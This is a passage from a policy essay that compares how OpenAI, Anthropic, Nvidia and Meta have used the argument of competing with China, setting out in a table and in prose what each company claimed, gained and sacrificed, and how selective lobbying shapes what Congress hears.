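| OpenAI, state laws and copyright, 2024–2026 | Resisting rules that cause long delays, accepting the rest | Compliance work and license fees | Opposed SB 1047, sought voluntary federal rules, later backed an Illinois bill |
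| OpenAI, American data centers, 2025–2026 | Building quickly | Little, since it needed the capacity anyway | Signed up for sites and asked for public help |
| OpenAI, Stargate UAE, 2025–2026 | Keeping chips where China can't rent them | Emirati capital and buildings | Joined the project, with checks on customers |
| Anthropic, chip controls, 2025–2026 | Tightening them | Almost nothing | Lobbied for them |
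| Anthropic, Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Cutting them off | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Cut them off |
| Anthropic, Gulf money, 2025–2026 | Staying at the frontier without giving autocracies leverage | A large source of capital | Took minority investments, opposed large data centers there |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, 2025–2026 | Supplying useful military models | Its two limits on use | Supplied most uses, kept the limits and lost the business |
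| Anthropic, delay, 2026 | Slowing down only within the American lead | Ground lost to American rivals | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

Anthropic has the best record of acting on the argument against its own interests. It gave up customers because of China, and when it slowed down, the delay was shorter than its own estimate of the US lead. But its chip policy costs it little, and it accepted Gulf money when refusing would have been expensive. It did make a sacrifice in its dispute with the Pentagon, but for a different principle. Anyone who thinks competition with China outweighs everything else would count that dispute against the company.

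OpenAI has used the argument for more purposes and has made fewer visible sacrifices. Staying out of China costs it something, though Beijing would be unlikely to admit an uncensored ChatGPT anyway. Its pauses in 2026 were short and were prompted by what its own models had done. This doesn't establish that OpenAI is insincere, because on the invented numbers above, a sincere company would decline an expensive measure half the time.

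Nvidia has consistently taken the position that helps its sales. Meta's position is harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg endorsing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026. Yet Meta had published models that Chinese military researchers used, and it had opposed restrictions on publishing more. Publishing models does not slow a rival that downloads them, though Zuckerberg could defend it as a way to keep developers from adopting Chinese ones.

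### When companies speak about what they know

Companies can fairly reply that they speak most about the subjects they understand, which are usually the ones in which they have money at stake. Anthropic can see accounts that seem to be copying Claude, and Nvidia knows what its Chinese customers would buy instead. It would be unreasonable to expect a chip designer to volunteer opinions on copyright law, or to treat its silence as a sign of bad faith.

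A company can also use a true claim selectively. Anthropic benefits when officials believe that a chip shortage holds China back, but the Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the same shortage. Their statements are much better evidence for the claim than anything Anthropic gave up, because a sacrifice shows only that a company believes what it says.

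Selective use of the argument distorts the overall picture officials get more than it distorts any single statement. If every company presents evidence only for measures that help it, each statement may be accurate, but Congress will still hear too little about measures that help no company in particular. Anthropic argues for chip controls and Nvidia argues against them. No company has as obvious a reason to lobby for protecting models from foreign spies beyond the point where it is profitable, although that protection may do as much for the American lead as anything the companies have asked for.
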